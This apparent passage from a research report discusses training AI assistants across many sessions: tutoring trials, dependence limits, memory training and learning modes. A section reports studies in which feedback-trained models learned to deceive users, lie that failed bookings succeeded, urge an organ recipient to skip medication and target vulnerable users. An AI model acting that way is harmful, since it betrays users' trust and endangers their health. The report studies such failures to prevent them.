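The algorithm starts with sets of these three numbers from earlier students. It gives each set a starting probability based on whether a separate model, trained on students' past work, predicts that the new student is a fast or slow learner. After each problem, the algorithm raises the probability of the sets that made her number of attempts likely and lowers the probability of the others. If she needs eight attempts instead of the predicted three, the sets typical of slow learners become more probable.

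### Choosing the next problem

The reward for each choice is 1 if the difficulty suits the student's current skill, and it drops by 0.25 for each level the choice is off. Chung and colleagues set the right level by hand, using teaching expertise and data from a pilot study. The student should get easy problems while more than 60% of the initial gap remains, medium problems from 60%, hard ones from 40% and very hard ones from 20%.

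Under these rules, the slow learner should get three easy problems, one medium, one hard and then only very hard ones. A fast learner with $\tau$ at 0.5 should reach the very hard problems after one easy and one medium.

To choose a problem, the algorithm simulates 50 possible ten-problem futures for each of the four levels. It picks the level with the highest average total reward, updates its estimate of the student after she solves the problem, and plans again. It plans only within the current module, but what it learned about the student in earlier modules shapes its starting estimate. The reward does not include test scores. Chung and colleagues assumed that students who practise at the right level will learn more, and used the final exam to check this.

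### The exam without devices

Students took the exam on paper at school, without digital devices. Those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those with the fixed order (95% CI about 0.02 to 0.28). Chung and colleagues say this may equal six to nine months of schooling, because by some estimates students gain 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations in a school year. Those estimates are for general skills, so the conversion is very rough for a new subject such as Python.

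Beginners scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.01). Because students in both arms of the trial had the chatbot, the trial cannot show whether the chatbot itself helped or harmed them.

The result also depends on which students the analysis includes. Of the 1,047 students who enrolled, Chung and colleagues excluded 94 who did not complete the exam and 29 whom they flagged for cheating. They also excluded 154 final-year students, whose course ran on a faster schedule and who had the algorithm for only about half of it. That is a sensible reason to leave them out of a test of the algorithm. But with these students included, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

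Students with the adaptive order completed about as many problems as the other group, but they spent more time and made more attempts. In a statistical analysis, this extra effort accounted for essentially all of the gain. Chung and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative because they did not assign effort at random. They did randomise the chatbot's teaching style, using three sets of instructions based on different theories of learning, and found no meaningful difference in exam scores. These results suggest that what an assistant asks a user to do next may matter more than the style of its explanations.

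### Planning one problem ahead or ten

Before relying on the algorithm, Chung and colleagues compared it with simpler methods on simulated students. They based the simulated students on the records of ten pilot students whose data they had not used to train the prediction model. Each method's score is its average reward for matching difficulty to skill, with a maximum of 1.

| How the next problem is chosen | Average score |
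|---|---|
| At random | 0.499 |
| Fixed order | 0.578 |
| Best expected reward on the next problem only | 0.931 |
| Planning ten problems ahead | 0.942 |
| Planning ahead with the student's true numbers | 0.982 |

Planning ahead scored only 0.011 higher than the one-step method, which considered one problem at a time and achieved 97% of planning's improvement over the fixed order. Knowing the student's true state would have added another 0.040. For slow learners, the one-step method scored slightly higher than planning (0.907 against 0.903).

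This is some support for keeping a short objective and improving what it measures. It fits Bellman's result that a one-step reward can produce good long-run behaviour if it properly values the state the user ends up in. In Taipei, the thresholds for moving to harder problems served much the same purpose, because they encoded expert judgement about a good pace.

Immediate and later benefits hardly conflict in this simulation, because the problem with the highest immediate reward is usually also good for the student later. An office worker who asks for a formula does face a conflict, because the answer that pleases her most today may teach her the least, so planning could matter much more there. The simulation also assumed that students learn exactly as the algorithm's equations predict, and Chung and colleagues never tried the one-step method on real students. The 0.011 difference in simulated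 scores therefore doesn't show how much exam results would differ.

The simulation revealed a danger of training over a series. Chung and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose problems, using the same reward, and it learned to give everyone the hardest problems from the start. By their formula, this would earn 0.25 on the slow learner's first problem, 0.5 on the second and 1 on every later one, or about 0.92 on average over 15 problems. In the equations, harder problems always teach more and nobody gives up, so rushing a beginner lowers the reward very little. The researchers had to add a penalty for choosing hard problems too early. Anyone training an assistant on simulated users over many months would have to find such mistakes in a much more complicated model of the user.

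### A proposal with limits on dependence

Wang, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feeling Better*, propose a broader objective for chatbots that offer emotional support. They want such a chatbot to preserve four capacities in its users, namely regulating their emotions, coping actively with problems, making their own decisions and staying connected to other people. Their objective is a weighted sum of four scores:

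$$J = w_1 J_{\text{reply}} + w_2 J_{\text{conversation}} + w_3 J_{\text{long term}} + w_4 J_{\text{ending}}$$

The reply score covers qualities a judge can see in one message, such as empathy without flattery. The conversation score is the change in the user's sense of agency and readiness to cope over a session. The long-term score averages the four capacities over all sessions and adds a bonus if the user does better than expected given the stress she has faced. The ending score covers what happens when a company changes or withdraws the chatbot, including how distressed the user is and whether she finds other support.

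The objective also sets limits that the assistant may not break to get a higher total. Dependence, the share of occasions on which the user turns to the chatbot to manage her emotions rather than coping alone or talking to another person, must stay below a cap. Autonomy must stay above a minimum, and a personal decision counts as autonomous only if the user freely sought or endorsed the advice, her own goals shaped it, and she weighed it before acting. Social connection, measured by how connected she feels compared with the start, must also stay above a minimum.

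Limits can rule out the chatbot with the higher overall score. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for replies, 0.3 for conversations and 0.3 for the long term, ignoring endings. Chatbot A scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, for a total of 0.72. Chatbot B scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for a total of 0.71, so A is slightly better. But if users take 70% of their troubles to A and 50% to B, a cap of 60% rules A out. In training, a developer could subtract a penalty proportional to how far an assistant exceeds a limit.

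Someone could adapt this to skills by replacing the four capacities with unaided test scores. The cap would need to be set carefully, because a professional who delegates all her routine code may be content and lose nothing that matters to her. Wang and colleagues say that developers should interpret the dependence figure alongside changes in capability, and that users should be able to adjust the thresholds.

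Nobody has trained a system on this objective, and the equations sketch how one might do so. A developer would need repeated measurements of the same people, including during periods when they don't use the chatbot. The developer would also have to record which difficulties each person faced, whether they followed or revised the advice, and how often they turned to other people. Wang and colleagues recommend consent, minimal data collection and user control over what the system remembers.

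The field is far from having data on how users' capacities change over time. Wang and colleagues reviewed 91 papers and found none that measured users' capacities or followed users over time. Of the 60 that built or evaluated emotional-support systems, 57 aimed at relief. The reviewers read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed a few measurements.

### Training assistants to remember

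Other researchers have already trained assistants for use over many sessions, but to remember things about the user rather than improve her skills. In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user brings the assistant 20 problems, one per session. Each user has three fixed preferences, such as short answers with the main points at the end. She adds to her draft solution only when a reply is helpful and fits her preferences. Otherwise she repeats her preference. After each session, the assistant writes notes on what she wants and uses them in later sessions.

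Notes of this kind raised the share of correct final solutions from 41.8% to 46.4% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and users had to repeat a preference twice per session instead of three times. A smaller Qwen model did slightly worse with notes (35.2%) than without (36.2%), but reached 39.6% after Mehri and colleagues trained it to write better notes. In a study with 19 people who each completed three sessions per assistant, conversations became shorter when the assistant had notes.

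The training reward comes from a single session. A language-model judge checks whether the notes include every preference the user stated in that session, with no invented ones. This single-conversation objective helps over many sessions because good notes leave the assistant better prepared for the next one.

Mehri and colleagues treat the accuracy of the user's solution as a sign of what she learned, but she writes it with the assistant's help. Her knowledge doesn't grow from one problem to the next, and she is never tested without the assistant. An assistant with a good memory could make users more likely to miss chances to learn. If an office worker once asks for a formula without an explanation, the assistant might never offer her an explanation again.

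*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent with a reward that spans multiple sessions. The agent reads up to 32 sessions of a long conversation in order and decides after each part what to store, update or delete in its memory. It then answers questions about what people said, and the reward depends on how closely its answers match the correct ones, with a penalty if the memory gets too large. Its accuracy score was 50.6, compared with 43.1 for its closest predecessor.

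The main difficulty was deciding which session deserved the credit or blame for an answer. A bad deletion in session 3 could ruin an answer after session 32. Yan and colleagues dealt with this in two ways:

1. They labelled each question with the session that contained the evidence for it, and gave that session the credit for the answer.
2. They saved the agent's memory before each session, replayed some sessions several times from the same saved memory, and compared the results. Since every replay began in the same state, earlier sessions could not explain the differences.

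Without the replays, the score fell from 49.7 to 46.6 with the same answering model. The length of the series mattered more. When Yan and colleagues trained on 32 sessions from the start, the score rose to 47 and then fell to 27, as the agent lost over 70% of the facts it needed. Training was stable when they started with 8 sessions and then moved to 16 and 32.

### Too few outcomes to say which conversation helped

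Neither solution works for users' skills. A developer can trace a fact to its source, but has no label showing which conversation taught an office worker to write formulas. An experimenter can copy a memory file and replay a session from it, but cannot return a person to an earlier level of skill and give her a different explanation.

Companies have so many conversations that the difficulty of measuring each one's long-run effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose a user has 200 conversations in a year, and an assistant that explains its answers in all of them raises her unaided score by 0.20 standard deviations. If every explanation contributes equally, each adds 0.001 standard deviations. A holdout trial of two assistants could detect the total effect with about 390 people in each group, but the developer would learn only which assistant was better over the whole year.

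To estimate the effect of a single explanation, the developer could have the assistant decide at random in each conversation whether to explain. Most users would then get between 86 and 114 explanations, so the number would vary little between users. Detecting the effect from the final scores would take about 157,000 users, 200 times as many as the trial with two assistants. That calculation assumes that all explanations are equally useful, and a training algorithm would need to find out whether they are.

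Testing the same people more often can add little information. If a user's scores in different months have a correlation of 0.8, ten monthly tests of that user are equivalent to only about 1.2 tests of different people when the developer compares the average scores of two groups. Chung and colleagues partly avoided this problem by observing each student on roughly 150 problems and rewarding the algorithm for every choice, not for the exam alone.

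Wang and colleagues suggest micro-randomised trials, in which an experimenter repeatedly varies one choice for the same person and measures the effect soon afterwards. A developer could vary whether the assistant explains a formula and then ask the user to write a similar one the next day. This needs far fewer people than measuring a general score a year later, because a single explanation has a larger effect on the next day's formula. But the next day's result is a proxy and can mislead like any other.

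### Simulated years and models that retire early

A developer could simulate a year of conversations with a user instead of waiting for them to happen, but the simulated user would have to learn, forget, practise without the assistant, lose interest and sometimes leave. The simulated users in MultiSessionCollab do none of these things, and Mehri and colleagues list changing preferences as one of the features still to be added.

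Small errors in such a simulation grow over time. Suppose a simulated user keeps 95% of what she has learned from one week to the next, while real users keep 90%. After one week the difference is five percentage points, which an experiment could easily miss. After half a year the simulated user still has 26% of the original gain and the real one 6%. An assistant trained on the simulation would value early lessons about four times too highly. To correct the rate of forgetting, the developer would have to follow real people for long enough to measure it.

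Real users may outlast the model they started with, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a score that arrives after a year would be too late to train that model. The user may also have had two or three models in that time. The data would still help the developer estimate the value of different user states, and those values could be used in the next model's reward for each conversation. This assumes that people learn in much the same way from the new model, which the developer would have to check whenever that model behaves very differently.

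Ordinary delays also cause trouble. In the Taipei pilot study, technical problems stopped the algorithm from updating reliably. In the main trial, delays in linking to the government's learning system contributed to the final-year students' late start.

### A reason to change what the user wants

Even with enough data, a developer might have good reason not to train an assistant across many conversations. Training on single conversations may neglect a user's skills, but it never favours a reply for how it will change what she wants later. A multi-session objective reinforces any change in the user that raises later rewards. The assistant might raise them by improving her skills, but it might also lower her expectations, steer her towards tasks it does well, make her trust it too much to check its work, or drive away people whose scores are poor.

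Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed, but an assistant that talks to someone for months can change them. If the reward depends on the user's current preferences, the assistant can increase it either by satisfying those preferences or by changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy. Micah Carroll and colleagues analysed this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

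A hypothetical user wants to become good at writing reports. She rates a conversation 0.6 if the assistant helps her write and 0.3 if it writes the report for her. Suppose the assistant could use two conversations, which she would rate 0.3 each, to persuade her that writing is a waste of her time. After that, she would rate a conversation 0.9 if the assistant wrote the report for her.

| Conversations | Total if the assistant helps her write | Total if it persuades her to stop |
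|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

An assistant trained on one conversation at a time would help the user write, while one trained across ten would talk her out of writing. Ten conversations of persuasion and finished reports are worth only 3.0 by her original preferences, though she is doing well by her new ones. It isn't obvious which preferences should count, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an assistant should aim for when preferences change. They found that each either gave the assistant reasons to influence people in unwanted ways or made it too cautious to be useful.

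Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training on user feedback can readily teach language models to manipulate and deceive users. They repeatedly trained models on the approval or disapproval of simulated users in conversations about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. When a booking failed, the trained assistant told the user it had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In the conversations about risky decisions, users acted on the assistant's advice and reported back, and the assistant learned to encourage harmful actions when this led to better feedback later in the conversation. In one example, it told an organ recipient that missing a dose of medication would not matter much.

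In some experiments, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, and the assistant learned to recognise these users and behave well towards everyone else. Williams and colleagues also tried ordinary safety training and using language-model judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data. Both helped in some settings, but sometimes the assistant's harmful behaviour became subtler. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

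The researchers designed these simulated users to be open to manipulation, so the experiments don't measure how many real people would respond this way. But they show that a small minority is enough, and a company with many millions of users probably has such a minority.

### What a developer could do about it

Defenders of multi-session objectives can point out that Williams and colleagues' assistants learned to manipulate people within single conversations. Williams and colleagues say one cause is short-sighted feedback, since users may approve of a reply before its harm appears. A reward that included the organ recipient's health a month later would penalize the advice to skip a dose. A single-conversation objective therefore removes the incentive to change people for the sake of later conversations, but not the incentive to please them in ways that harm them.

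Which outcome the developer rewards also matters a great deal. Changing the report writer's wishes raises her ratings, but not her score on a writing test she takes without the assistant. If the developer rewards progress on a skill she chose at the start, the assistant gains nothing by persuading her to give it up. The developer would have to test everyone who started, including those who left, because otherwise the assistant would gain by driving away weak learners. The assistant would still have a reason to influence which skill she chooses, or to push her to practise more than she wants.

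Limits on dependence such as those of Wang and colleagues could help if they apply to each user. If 98% of users take 40% of their problems to the assistant and the other 2% take all of them, the average is about 41%, well below a cap of 60%, even though the assistant has made 2% of users completely dependent. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining dependence for an individual user, but a developer who measures it with anonymous surveys would see only the average.

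Another approach is to reward the assistant for changing some parts of the user state but not others. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed training of this kind in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The developer would calculate later rewards as if the user's wishes had developed without the assistant's influence, so the assistant would gain nothing by changing them. A tutor trained this way would be rewarded for improving a student's skills but not for changing her ambitions. But a good lesson often makes people want to learn more, and it would be hard to know what a user would have wanted if she had never talked to the assistant.

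A developer can also rely on an overseer to judge an action's long-term effects. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar and colleagues trained agents to maximise only the reward for the current step, which included an overseer's opinion of how useful that step would be later. The agent never learns from what happens afterwards, so it can't discover a way of influencing people that works months later unless the overseer already approves of it. In their experiments, this prevented several forms of cheating that ordinary multi-step training produced.

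To account for skills, the judge would estimate how much a conversation is likely to improve what the user can do alone. This amounts to adding a term to the reward for the user's state at the end of the conversation. The accuracy of the judge's assumptions about how people learn would limit how well the assistant could build skills, so the developer would have to check those assumptions against tests of real users months later.

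## Handling long-run effects outside the reward

A developer who doubts that any judge can estimate how much a user learns from a conversation can leave the training reward unchanged and address skills and dependence elsewhere. The developer can add a teaching mode, let users choose the assistant's role, ask them to try a problem before the assistant helps, or test each model for unwanted behavior before release.

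Limiting the reward to one conversation makes it easier to check. Anyone can read a transcript and decide whether a judge's score of 9 out of 10 was fair, but nobody can check a prediction of the user's skill next year until the year has passed. The developer also doesn't have to follow people for months or link their conversations to test results, and the assistant is not rewarded for changing what users will want later. People who only want the work done can get it without being taught how to do it. Anderson and colleagues, who want long-term outcomes to count when people ask for personal advice, still consider immediate preference a reasonable objective for summarising, coding, looking things up and many other productivity tasks, though they did not test this judgement.

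They don't think product design is enough for personal advice. If a company trains a model to win approval in the next reply, they argue, any rules it adds will work against that training, and the company may gradually weaken them as it tunes the product. The evidence is mixed. Extra instructions were enough to turn an ordinary chatbot into the hint-giving tutor that did not lower the Turkish pupils' exam results. According to PsyPost, practice scores counted towards those pupils' grades, so they had a reason to want answers. But OpenAI reports that a mode built from instructions can behave inconsistently.

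### Study mode and Guided Learning

OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. When a user selects "Study and learn" and asks a question, the assistant responds with guiding questions and hints instead of a finished answer. It also gives quizzes with feedback, and judges the user's level from her answers and its memory of earlier chats. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the mode consists of instructions that the company wrote with teachers and learning specialists. OpenAI chose instructions because it could revise them quickly, even though they caused some mistakes and inconsistent behaviour. It planned to later train its main models to teach this way. That would bring teaching back into the reward, but the reward could still cover a single conversation, since a judge can see whether the assistant gave a learner hints or the answer.

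Google's equivalent, Guided Learning in the Gemini app, also uses questions, step-by-step help and feedback. Tech & Learning's *Gemini's Guided Learning Mode From Google AI* reports that it runs on LearnLM, a family of models that Google trained for teaching, whereas many other tools rely on instructions. Google claims this gives it an advantage, but Macina and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since a careful prompt improved an untrained model more than their training did.

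Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of Guided Learning that Google and its partner Fab AI ran in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for about two months. Students worked in pairs on a shared device. Their teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion afterwards. An outside company set and scored the tests.

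Students in the Guided Learning classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than students in ordinary lessons (95% CI 0.03 to 0.49). The gain was larger for students who were already good at mathematics. The estimates imply an effect of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average and 0.06 for a student who started one standard deviation below.

OpenAI's trial of study mode had a similar comparison group, which had access to Google Search and YouTube with AI-generated summaries switched off. The trial found a gain in microeconomics but no clear gain in neuroscience. Technical problems reduced some students' time with study mode before the neuroscience exam, which may have hidden a benefit.

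Both trials therefore compared a learning mode with having no AI. A student deciding whether to switch the mode on already has the ordinary chatbot, and the trials don't establish that she would learn more with the mode than without it. The best evidence on this is still the Turkish school experiment, in which students with the hint-giving tutor did better than those with the plain chatbot but no better than those who practiced without AI. At Middlebury College, students learned more with an ordinary chatbot than without one, so a special mode isn't always necessary.

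Teachers can also guide students' use of AI without a special mode. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, two sections of an economics course had the same lectures, assignments and paper exams, but only one section could use AI, with guidance. Gizmodo's *This Professor Let Half His Class Use AI. Here's What Happened* reports that the students who could use AI were more engaged and confident but did no better in supervised exams. With only two sections, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain or loss in exam scores.

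### Who switches a learning mode on

In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the Guided Learning classes used it for at least the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. But Google had restricted their accounts to Guided Learning, and teachers had built lessons around it. Google notes that when people can choose, uptake of a new tool or programme tends to stay around 5%.

Google estimates that completing the 12 hours raised a student's score by 0.38 standard deviations. If only 5% of students did so by choice and gained as much, the average over all students would rise by about 0.02 standard deviations, and most of the benefit would be lost.

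Estonia has had more success with a school app that asks questions instead of giving answers. Thian reports in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that the app runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's education version of ChatGPT, and has reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools. According to Apolitical, 7,700 students had activated accounts by March 2026, about two months after the national release, and just under half of them used the app each week. If about 20,000 students were eligible, fewer than one in five used it weekly.

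Students may like a learning tool but not choose to use it. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students rated an AI-supported worked example well when the researchers assigned it, but few picked it when they could choose their own materials, possibly because they judged the effort against the immediate task. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes assistants with general, homework and practice modes. Students favoured the general and homework modes over practice, and homework mode accounted for 54% of conversations.

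The students who most need practice may be the least likely to choose it. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) cites research in which strong students used an AI tutor selectively, while weaker students tended to ask it for help before trying the problem. Time pressure also matters. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) reports a small field study in which students doing evening homework used an AI tutor mainly to check answers or get unstuck, and seldom opened the follow-up questions it offered.

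Other people can make up for some of this. In a survey of 1,000 American college students reported by USC Today, most used AI to get quick solutions, but those whose professors encouraged thoughtful use were more likely to use it for learning, though they may also have differed in other ways. A platform can also start the teaching itself. In the British trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a mathematics website opened a tutoring chat when a student got the first question of a unit wrong. Students who cancelled the chat got a short written hint instead of the answer.

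### Letting the user choose a role

Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose what kind of help they get. The assistant can be a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with the user, or a coach that challenges her when it matters. When the assistant disagrees with her, it gives a short reason based on her own goals, and she can overrule it or change its role. The office worker could choose the concierge for her formulas and the coach for the reports she wants to write better. This answers much of the objection that the assistant is paternalistic, although they concede that default settings and labels still steer people.

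They also want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being. The ordinary assistant would keep its reward, but the new mode would need a different one. Companies would contact volunteers days or weeks later to ask about things like regret or progress towards a goal. They would use the answers first to evaluate the mode and then, if the measures proved valid, to train it. The assistant would also look for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, or reliance on it for everyday decisions. It could then point out the pattern and ask whether the user wanted a different mode. Only people who agreed to this would give up some of the privacy that a one-conversation reward protects.

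Anderson and colleagues argue for these ideas without testing them. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) provides the closest evidence, from high-school students who used AI as a tutor, a collaborator or a solver. When the AI acted as a solver, students did less on their own before turning to it. They worked through the material most actively with the tutor, but also showed the most signs of stress. These measures describe students during the sessions, so they don't establish that the tutor left them more capable.

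Letting users choose the AI's role also works only if they choose well. Someone who wants to hear that her plan is brilliant has little reason to pick the coach. Users rated potentially disempowering conversations with Claude higher than other conversations, which suggests that many of the people at risk would be content with the role the AI already plays for them.

### Asking for an attempt first

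An interface can limit users' choice by making them try a task before it helps. Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One design made people decide for themselves before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked.

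These designs reduced over-reliance, meaning that people using them accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs were also most helpful to people who enjoy thinking hard, who probably needed the help least.

Catching a wrong suggestion during a task is different from doing the task alone later. In Trattner's trial with health claims, committing to a judgement first did not improve later unaided work, and the logic-puzzle experiment gives only weak support for thinking before asking. The evidence therefore supports asking for an attempt when a wrong answer could do damage, but it is much weaker for the claim that doing so builds skill.

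Competition makes unpopular designs hard to keep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company requires users to try a problem before its assistant helps, and that this raises the unaided skill of those who stay by 0.10 standard deviations. If 30% of users leave for a rival that answers at once and gain nothing, the original users still gain 0.07 on average. But the company loses customers for a benefit that goes to users, so it has little reason to do this alone. Schools and employers can keep such a design more easily because they can choose the product for everyone, although a student can still use a different assistant at home.

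### Scoring replies for signs of dependence

A company can also test a model before release for habits that might make people dependent, without changing how users access it. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test for emotional support, called Cognitive Atrophy Bench. The paper uses "cognitive atrophy" for replies that shift coping, interpretation or decisions from the user to the AI, so the benchmark measures replies and not any decline in users.

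They took 1,576 real counselling conversations and had five models respond to the clients' messages. Reviewers training in clinical psychology then scored a sample of the replies on features that three clinical experts had defined, such as whether a reply gave orders, asked open questions or assumed too much about the person. The reviewers agreed with the experts on 79% of judgements. Each reply's risk score is

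$$\mathrm{ARI} = \tfrac{1}{4}(D + E + R + F)$$

Here $D$ covers habits thought to cause dependence, such as solving the problem for the user. $E$ covers poorly judged empathy, $R$ covers response style, and $F$ is the fraction of the five warning flags that reviewers raised. Each ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is worse.

On single messages, the models' average scores ranged from 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.61 for GPT-5.3. All five responded to signs that a user was at risk, but adapted little when one wanted a solution. Over ten turns, all five asked fewer open questions.

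The formula weights the four parts equally, which affects the ranking. Claude scored 0.80, 0.43, 0.27 and 0.58 on the parts, for an overall score of 0.52. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.81, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.66, for an overall score of 0.60. The two models barely differed on the habits thought to induce dependence. Almost two-thirds of the gap came from response style, where Claude did better mainly because it asked more open questions. If open questions matter little to users, most of Claude's advantage would disappear.

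Badawi and colleagues did not follow any users, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that a lower score leads to less dependence or better coping. They offer the benchmark as a tool for testing such effects. The clients' messages come from recorded sessions with human counsellors, so a model's reply cannot change what the client writes next. In *When AI helps too much*, a summary for general readers, Badawi and Dolatabadi (2026) add that they don't claim a single conversation causes harm.

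Nobody has yet tested whether the benchmark score predicts how users cope alone, and most research on AI tutors likewise relies on ratings of teaching quality that have not been compared with outcomes. Some low-scoring replies may be the right ones, since a person in distress may need clear instructions more than an open question. A holdout trial of two assistants with very different scores could test whether the score is a good proxy.

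Until someone runs such a trial, the benchmark is more useful for noticing changes than for ranking models. If a new version gives far more orders than the last one, the company has a reason to read the new version's conversations before release. Using the score as a reward would be premature, because an assistant could improve its score by adding an open question to every reply.

### The lightest measure for four situations

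For each situation, the table lists the least intrusive measure that has some evidence behind it. The evidence is strongest for learners and weakest for people who want emotional support.

| Situation | Lightest measure | Evidence for it | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | A learning mode that a teacher or school switches on; for someone studying alone, a question about whether she wants to learn or just needs the answer | Guided Learning beat ordinary lessons in Sierra Leone; hints avoided the harm that a plain chatbot did to Turkish pupils | Whether study mode or Guided Learning beats the ordinary chatbot, and whether gains last |
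| Professional | The ordinary assistant, plus regular practice without it where mistakes endanger other people | Support agents kept some of what they had learned when their assistant failed; Polish doctors found fewer growths without AI after it arrived, but experienced Norwegian doctors' results barely changed | Unaided skill after a year with a general assistant |
| Emotional support | Grading replies for flattery, in training and before release | Flattery in ChatGPT fell after OpenAI added such grades to the reward | Whether less flattery, a chosen role or a better benchmark score reduces dependence |
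| One-off task | Nothing beyond the one-conversation reward | If the user will not need the skill again, no later result depends on it | How well an assistant can tell that a request is a one-off |
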